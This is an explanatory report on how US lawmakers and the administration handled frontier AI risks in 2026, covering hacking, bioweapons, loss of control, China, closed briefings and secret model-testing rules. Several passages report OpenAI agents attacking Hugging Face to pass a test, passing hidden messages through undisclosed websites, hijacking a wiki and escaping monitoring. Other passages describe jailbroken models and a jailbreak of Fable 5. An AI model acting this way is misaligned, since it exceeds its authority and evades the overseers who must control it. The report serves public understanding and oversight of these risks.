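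In September, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for formal talks with AI developers, as Gold (2026) reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. In November, Hickenlooper included blackouts among the dangers of AI.

Mythos and the Hugging Face attack are strong evidence that AI can find serious flaws and break into a real company, but neither case involved a hospital or a utility. An attacker who wants to cut off electricity has to reach the equipment that controls it, understand how that equipment works and avoid the operators who can run it by hand. Better hacking models make it easier to reach the equipment, and perhaps to do the other two, but no public test has shown a model doing all three against a working grid.

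Defenders may have an advantage over attackers if they get the best models first, which was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos to software companies. But that depends on which defenders have access. The Latta letter cited an April news report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps protect infrastructure, did not have Mythos.

A classified briefing would be very useful here because officials may know which systems remain open to attack and whether foreign hackers are using AI against them. They have good reasons not to publish that information. The signatories warned against giving adversaries "a target map" of important software.

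### Biological and chemical weapons

Instructions for making dangerous germs and chemicals are already partly public. Most people can't use them because they lack practical skills, such as keeping cells alive or working out why an experiment failed. Lawmakers worry that a model could teach someone those skills, or help a trained scientist design something more dangerous than what exists in nature.

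Latta, Matsui and the other signatories warned that models could acquire abilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research before federal agencies had time to adjust. Banks named biosecurity in his own letter that month, and Hickenlooper listed biological risk among the problems that the next Senate majority leader should address. These letters contain almost no test results. The closest thing to evidence in the Latta letter is that several developers have been experimenting with restricting advanced life-science models to vetted users, which suggests that the companies take the danger seriously but does not show how large it is.

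The results of one randomised trial are fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better and more direct evidence than a written exam, since a model can score well on an exam without making anyone better at laboratory work.

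With 153 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, especially on tasks that few novices manage with or without help. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Because the participants were beginners, the trial cannot show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill and may need only the design. It also did not cover chemical weapons.

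Secrecy is easier to justify for this danger than for any of the others, because a detailed account of which questions a model answered well would help someone trying to build a weapon. The Latta letter therefore asked for a way to share such results through restricted channels. Officials could tell members in a secure room how newer models performed in tests that nobody can safely publish.

### Loss of control and recursive self-improvement

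Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and nobody can reliably stop it. It might happen if a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach. It might also happen gradually, if AI systems designed their own successors so quickly that people no longer understood what they were building.

Banks gave the fullest Republican account of this danger in a mid-May letter to five senior officials, which his office published in *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He praised the administration's handling of Mythos, then raised problems well beyond hacking. He wrote that it was unresolved whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and that the question mattered more because companies were pursuing superintelligence. He added that the major developers themselves believed current science could not yet deal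 with some of the risks. He also asked what companies should have to report if a model tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of their systems.

Yet Banks also wanted the United States to develop advanced AI before China does. He compared AI to atomic weapons and described a threshold at which AI systems would outperform humans at making AI breakthroughs and then build ever more powerful systems. "America must reach this threshold before the PRC," he wrote. He called winning the race while managing the dangers a "dual mandate".

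Hickenlooper, Banks's partner on the jobs bill, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 19 November letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked Democratic leaders to consider banning recursive self-improvement so that AI systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them". Both senators think self-improving AI could be decisive and hard to control, but Banks is more afraid of China having it and Hickenlooper of anyone having it.

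Banks's position makes sense if an American developer can keep control of such a system, or has a better chance of doing so than a Chinese one. If neither can, being first only means that the accident happens in the United States. Banks rejected arms-control agreements because he expected China to cheat. But he proposed that American officials could hold more limited talks on any policy that would be in the national interest even if China did not follow it. Some limits on self-improving AI might pass that test if officials concluded that such AI endangered the country that built it.

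The evidence for the first part of the danger is good, since agents at OpenAI and other companies have already acted against their developers' intentions. It is less clear that nobody could have stopped them. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but they were trying to pass a test, not to keep themselves running. A system trying to avoid being shut down would be much harder to stop.

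Amodei's account of faster progress is evidence of the early stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people do research. Banks and Hickenlooper are concerned about a later stage, in which people are no longer needed. Progress could stall before then, for example if AI systems ran short of computing power or proved poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. Nobody has shown that it will stall, or that developers would keep control if it continued.

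Companies hold most of the information about this danger, and they can share much of it without breaking secrecy laws. Officials who have tested the models could tell members whether those models tried to evade their controls, and which agency, if any, has a plan for shutting one down. The officials could not say whether people will be able to control superintelligence, because that is an open scientific question.

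### China stealing or matching American models

China could obtain an American developer's abilities in three ways. A spy or hacker could steal a model's weights, after which the developer's safeguards and limits on access would no longer matter. A Chinese company could use distillation, sending an American model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Or Chinese developers could catch up through their own research.

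Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, concentrated on theft. In an April 2026 letter, they asked nine AI companies how the companies detected and guarded against Chinese espionage. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, lists state-backed programmes, infiltration of companies and coercion among the methods the two senators feared.

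Democrats share this concern. In 2025, Mark Kelly of Arizona joined Young on a bill that would require the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to write a security framework for sensitive AI systems (PYMNTS, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI*, 2025). The 16 Democrats who signed the Latta letter also agreed that China would almost certainly try to obtain, copy or steal models like Mythos.

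The public evidence is stronger for distillation than for stolen weights. The Latta letter cited an April 2026 White House memorandum that described industrial-scale distillation campaigns, based mainly in China, which used proxy accounts and tricks to get around safeguards. The letter also mentioned reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through a contractor's systems, but noted that no weights were stolen in that case. The incident was still a warning, because Anthropic had tried to limit who could use the model. Distillation, however, copies some of a model's abilities and may produce a weaker version than stolen weights would provide.

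Chinese models worry lawmakers even when no theft is involved. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter about the government's testing of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. He wanted businesses to be able to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, a group of senators including Warner warned that if the administration restricted American models case by case and without explanation, Chinese ones would look cheaper, easier to get and more predictable (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They called for a clear public framework, whereas opponents of regulation use the competition with China to argue against new rules.

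Of these dangers, the one from China is the hardest to assess without intelligence reports. Spy agencies may know which companies China has broken into, whether it has the weights of any American models, and how good its unreleased models are. Making this public could reveal how the agencies learned it. The intelligence committees should already be hearing about much of this under the law on intelligence activities, but other members of Congress have to ask.

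### Where the parties agree and where they differ

Republicans and Democrats are closest on cyberattacks and China, which fit familiar ideas about national security. Republicans who worry about AI often start with these two and then raise other risks, as Banks did. Democrats more often also raise AI's effects on ordinary life. Hickenlooper's letter discussed young people's careers, electricity bills and farmers' water before the risk of a catastrophic incident, and then warned of extreme inequality.

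Concern about lost jobs crosses party lines. Hawley's concern for workers is close to that of many Democrats, and two Republicans besides Banks, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, co-sponsored the jobs-data bill. Hawley has also gone further than any other Republican on AI agents that escape control. His call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). In September he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

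Lawmakers differ most over how likely the worst outcomes are and how much those risks should slow the industry. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, found that the alarm in September was mostly among Democrats. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York wanted to slow development to avoid a possible catastrophe. Thune, asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, spoke instead of "potential consequential risks" and said that some people always describe the worst case. He thought guardrails made sense for frontier models but wanted a "light touch" and stressed the race with China.

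House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said Congress might need to act but put much of the responsibility on companies. He told reporters that Congress was not the expert on AI because its members were "not in the frontier labs".

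## Closed-door briefings by AI companies and outside experts

Lawmakers could learn a good deal about frontier models without the administration's help. The companies that built the models and scientists who had studied them were willing to talk, and neither group needed government permission to describe its own work.

The best-documented company sessions were held by the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In December 2025, two of its subcommittees held an open hearing on emerging technology and cyber threats. The witnesses included a Google vice president and Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). In March 2026, the committee met with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The sessions that followed in April and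 May were closed and dealt with particular models.

### The April briefings for committee staff

On 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings. Anthropic had announced 16 days earlier that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release. OpenAI also had a new model to explain, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had decided to release in tiers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quoted a committee aide who said the sessions covered the new models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. The sessions also touched on the White House's accusation that China was copying American models on an industrial scale.

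The aide called the briefings "proactive engagement" but did not disclose what the companies had told the staff. The "classified" label suggests that the discussion drew on government secrets, or that the committee wanted to be able to raise them.

These two sessions were part of a larger effort. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House, and Anthropic said it regularly told congressional staff what its models could do. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, was also hosting private roundtables with technology executives. He said such contacts helped make sure "Congress is asking the right questions".

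Members had reacted much more strongly to a demonstration the day before. Government researchers at a Department of Homeland Security centre that studies how terrorists adopt new technology had invited all House members to question "jailbroken" models, whose safety restrictions have been removed or bypassed. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints an account of the session. The researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. The model with its safeguards intact refused, while the one with its refusal mechanism switched off gave step-by-step instructions.

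Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, called the presentation "rather frightening" and said Congress was "light years behind".

The demonstration showed that some models will answer such questions. But the members in the room would have had trouble telling a fluent wrong answer about a nuclear bomb from a right one, so their reactions are weak evidence of how much these models would help an attacker. The researchers also withheld the models' names, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

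### The Mythos demonstration of 13 May

At a closed briefing three weeks later, members of the committee watched the Mythos model find flaws in software and reason about them. Graham led the briefing with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, according to a report in The Hill cited by CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. An aide who attended called it one of the first live demonstrations Congress had received, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*.

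A second person who knew about the session called it "productive". Members of both parties mainly wanted to know how the United States could stay ahead in AI by keeping its lead in computing power and keeping advanced chips away from China. They also discussed safeguards for future models and the risk to water systems and to state and local governments.

Members also asked whether the legal dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" was affecting other agencies' use of the company's models. The Pentagon had applied the label after the company resisted pressure to let it use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in ways the company opposed. The National Security Agency reportedly had Mythos, while CISA reportedly lacked full access. The Pentagon said it was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, even though it had blacklisted the company.

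Several of the members best placed to act on the briefing missed it. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, told CyberScoop he had been unable to attend. Ogles, who was planning a hearing on Mythos in his subcommittee, had a scheduling conflict. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on that subcommittee, had other commitments and was due to get a summary from aides, which would not let her question Anthropic herself.

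The committee's Democrats were also asking for a classified briefing with Anthropic, which suggests that the private May session had left out classified material.

### Sanders's briefing for senators

In the Senate, Sanders tried to reach his colleagues through scientists. After meeting technology leaders in California in February, he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*. In April he held a public discussion with American and Chinese computer scientists, where he complained that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*.

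Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. By the next day, Sanders had written to all his colleagues, pointing to Coxon's post. In the letter, quoted by Curi (2026) in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, he promised a private briefing with leading experts to "discuss this recent incident and the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". He scheduled the one-hour briefing for the afternoon of 16 September on Capitol Hill.

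He announced three speakers. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of the technology he helped create. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside researchers who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

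Hinton warned as he left the session that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits, according to Fourlis's HuffPost Greece article *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence", 2026). A list of key points above the article adds that Hinton stressed the danger of recursive self-improvement and proposed a law requiring shut-off mechanisms in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, reportedly objected that this could harm innovation. HuffPost Greece says that AI wrote the list and that it may contain errors, so these details are less certain than Hinton's warning. Paul's objection also does not establish that he attended the session.

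There seems to be no public count of the senators who attended, in total or by party, and no detailed account from any of them. Sanders had invited both parties, and press reports called the briefing bipartisan. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He is campaigning for a federal AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them, so he has good reason to describe the mood as favourable.

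As majority leader, Schumer drew more than 60 senators to a similar event, his first closed forum with technology executives, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Sanders held no such post, and senators who disagreed with him could stay away. Without an attendance figure, outsiders cannot tell whether he reached undecided senators or mostly those who already shared his view.

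### What companies choose to show

In a company briefing, the company chooses the model, the task and the speakers. A live demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something, but it reveals much less about how often the model fails, how it behaves when it is not being monitored or what the company's unreleased models can do. Members can ask about these things, but few could recognise an incomplete answer.

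The companies also have an interest in what lawmakers conclude. The committee aide said the Mythos demonstration had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models. That may be right, since CISA can hardly help utilities prepare for a tool it cannot examine. But Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, would also have wanted Congress to reach that conclusion.

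By September the companies were trying to influence specific rules. Semafor reported that AI developers and advocacy groups were giving congressional aides feedback on an unpublished draft of the Senate bill on catastrophic risks. The same week, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on requirements it said it already met, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Aides who learn about AI mainly from such companies may come to see the companies' existing practices as the natural standard.

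Some senators have objected to private sessions for years. Before Schumer's first forum in 2023, Hawley said he would not attend, and other critics argued that executives should testify in public (Fortune, 2023). Each participant got three minutes to speak, and the rules discouraged people from describing the discussion openly afterwards. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the organisers had barred the press and that senators sat without asking questions (Fortune, 2023). Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject.

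Warren made a similar complaint in 2026 about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. In a Senate Banking Committee statement, she said Huang had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators after declining to testify at a public hearing on AI in June. She wanted to ask him in public whether he had been lobbying against bipartisan bills to keep advanced chips from China's military. Executives who can meet senators privately have less reason to answer hostile questions on the record, where competitors and outside researchers could check their answers.

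Closed briefings also have advantages. One participant in the 2023 forums, quoted in Fortune (2023), was surprised by how well informed the senators were and saw around 80 aides taking notes. The Next Web pointed out that a private session reduces the pressure to perform for the cameras. Anthropic could also demonstrate a powerful hacking tool to members without broadcasting it in a televised hearing.

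### What outside experts can add

Outside experts have no product to sell, and some know things that AI companies have missed or would prefer not to discuss. Around the time Sanders announced his briefing, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages. The agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months. According to The Next Web, no monitoring system caught this, and two outside researchers discovered it by searching the internet. A senator briefed only by OpenAI might never have learned how much the company's monitoring had missed.

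Sanders's speakers were less disinterested than The Next Web suggested when it also described them as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. Tegmark's institute campaigns on this subject, and Sanders chose the speakers after announcing a bill to ban superintelligence, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. At Sanders's April event, every panellist agreed that warnings from people such as Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, were not overstated, and Tegmark thought the risk was even higher.

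None of the three announced speakers was known for doubting the danger, so senators would have had to look elsewhere for the opposing case. It would also have helped them to distinguish Cotra's findings about what agents had done from Hinton's and Tegmark's forecasts.

Independent scientists also lack access to government intelligence, so they usually cannot tell senators whether a foreign government is preparing an attack or has stolen an American AI model.

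### Speed against secrecy

The best argument for these sessions is that they happened quickly and reached many people. Anthropic briefed the committee's staff 16 days after announcing Mythos and showed the model to members within about five weeks. Cotra was due to speak to senators three weeks after publishing the findings on the Hugging Face attack. Companies and researchers know their own results before officials do, and they can accept an invitation without waiting for several agencies to agree on what to reveal. But Schumer's request for officials to brief the whole Senate depended on the administration's consent.

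That spring, General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, briefed Warner and Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, about Mythos. Warner confirmed the briefing but gave no further details, according to Government Executive. Rudd could presumably tell them things that Anthropic could not, but the only people known to have been briefed were these two senators, who already had more access to classified information than most of their colleagues.

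An official's presence doesn't guarantee useful answers either. In the week of Sanders's briefing, PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had accused a senior Pentagon official of being frustratingly opaque about military priorities. But the jailbreaking demonstration in April showed that government researchers could be quick and candid when their department allowed it.

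For most members, companies and scientists were probably the fastest source of information about what the models could do, but they were a poor source on what the government was doing. On 13 May, members of Congress had to ask Anthropic whether the government was using its model. Anthropic might know which agencies had access to Mythos, but only the agencies could explain what they had learned from it.

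## The government's secret testing of AI models

The federal government was testing frontier models before 2026, and it published some of the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did most of this work. The Biden administration had created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus towards the commercial potential of AI, though the office would still look for safety problems, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

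No law required companies to let CAISI test their models, so CAISI relied on agreements with them. It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. A month later, President Trump gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies, and the public learned much less about the government's work on American models.

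### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs federal agencies and needed no vote in Congress. He had planned to sign it in May but delayed because he worried it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The final version gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

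The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals first with defence against hackers. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop them from duplicating searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws they find and get the most urgent fixes out first. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for their own defence.

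Section 3 of the order covers the testing of frontier models. It required the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and CISA to design the system within 60 days, by 1 August, in consultation with several White House officials and NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

The system begins with a classified process for benchmarking models, which means measuring and comparing them on a set of tasks. The tasks test "advanced cyber capabilities", which presumably include finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The agencies use the results to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.

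A developer that is still building a model can ask the government whether it will be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

The order's wording places the 30-day review period before a model's release to selected partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets it the same way. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If the order had been in force in April, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before Anthropic's selected partners received it.

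The order is vague about what a developer hands over, since "access" could mean anything from an account on the company's servers to a copy of the model's weights. The agencies were to settle this in a "voluntary framework" with developers, along with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, untrustworthy insiders, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

Anthropic's promises give some idea of what a review might involve. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the officials could test each independently. It also promised to provide technical staff to work with the government's testers, a large amount of computing power, and prompt notice of serious misuse or ways around its safeguards.

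The order does not require developers to take part. Section 3 states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also does not explain what happens if officials find a model dangerous and the developer still wants to release it. The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order, "while voluntary in form", builds significant government machinery for reviewing models.

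The testing process is designed for only one of the dangers that worry lawmakers, hacking. It would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The benchmarks also measure what a model can do, not whether it follows instructions. Section 3 does not require officials to test whether a model would knowingly exceed its authority, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

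The order also doesn't require any report or briefing to Congress. It may have changed which members are likely to hear about the tests. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST, while the NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees. The intelligence committees could argue that the law requires the NSA to keep them informed about its tests. But the NSA also protects government networks, and officials could describe the testing as part of that job rather than an intelligence activity.

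### A finished framework that stayed private

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline". The official would not describe its contents, identify who had seen it or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Forlini's sources described the document as a draft, so it may have been less finished than the official suggested. The participants also discussed open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but Axios could not learn what they said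 (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies that were not invited still did not know what the framework contained.

The administration has apparently never published its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September. It was also secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it.

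The order explicitly classifies the benchmarking process, but not the framework. Asked about this in August, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. It calls for internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment describes what the companies intend to do, so it doesn't replace information about how the government tests models.

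### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used a different power to require a licence for two models.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

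At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The ban took effect immediately and applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood from conversations with officials that the concern was a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found that certain prompts could make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

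Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, but the department did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* concluded that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. US export rules can also treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export, which would explain why the ban covered people in the country.

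Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners. A Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* said this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were not safe for the public.

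Anthropic disputed the technical grounds. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration code. If so, the order kept foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere, including from China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

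The government's public explanation focused more on Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and that its dealings with officials had damaged trust. Outsiders cannot judge those dealings. But the government has not published evidence that the jailbreak gave users an unusual ability, so Anthropic has the better technical argument on the public record.

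Some observers suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department could end such speculation by publishing guidance on what threat it saw, how a company could fix it and whether similar models would face the same treatment.

The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

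On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that he lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable 5 became available to customers again the next day.

The episode also made other developers' cooperation with the government less clearly voluntary. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It released the model publicly on 9 July. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release that month. There is no public sign that either company was ordered to do this, but both had just seen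 Commerce force a competitor's best models offline.

Such pressure is compatible with Executive Order 14409, because the order's promise not to create a mandatory licence applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so.

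### The testing centre's changing role

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results within the government.

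The change was controversial inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not say whether the centre could publish.

Senator Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who wanted businesses to know about flaws in Chinese models, protested on 26 June. In a letter released by his office, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help independent researchers and companies that develop their own tests.

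Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two agencies to work together. His complaint was more about American competitiveness than safety, which made it mild but also harder for the White House to dismiss as a demand for regulation.

CAISI still made some of its work public. NIST's website lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Officials may have been more willing to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models than in American ones. That would fit the administration's emphasis on competing with China, but one assessment is not enough to establish such a policy.

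On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In this usage, "super intelligence" means AI in general, including systems far less capable than people. NIST says the centre's job is to lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so it could in principle examine dangers that the NSA's classified benchmarks leave out.

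The centre has few resources for this testing. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April, the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

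The investigation, published on 8 November, also found that the White House was becoming more involved in the centre's work. Two former government officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a similar October report by The Information, which said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

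Critics worry that political advisers could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others think that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. More money would help it test more models, but would not stop advisers from interfering with unwelcome findings, and outsiders would struggle to notice changes to a report that was not meant to be published.

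### Which secrets are worth keeping

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmarks. A public list of the attacks that each model can carry out would help criminals choose a tool. It could also show them which kinds of software are vulnerable before anyone has fixed the flaws. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and the scores would stop measuring real ability. A developer that knew the exact threshold might aim to keep its model just below it.

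Companies also have reason to want confidentiality, because they are showing the government unreleased products and a leak could help a competitor or a foreign spy. The reviews are voluntary, so a developer that did not trust officials with its secrets could decline to take part.

These arguments are much weaker when applied to the framework, because an attacker gains little from knowing how a company asks for a review, who signs a nondisclosure agreement or how long officials can keep a model. Forlini could not determine whether the administration was protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or acting for some other reason.

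Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the unpublished framework. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complained that, judging by leaks, the framework did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Neither Cato nor AI Now can examine the existing rules, though they would probably disagree about what the rules should be.

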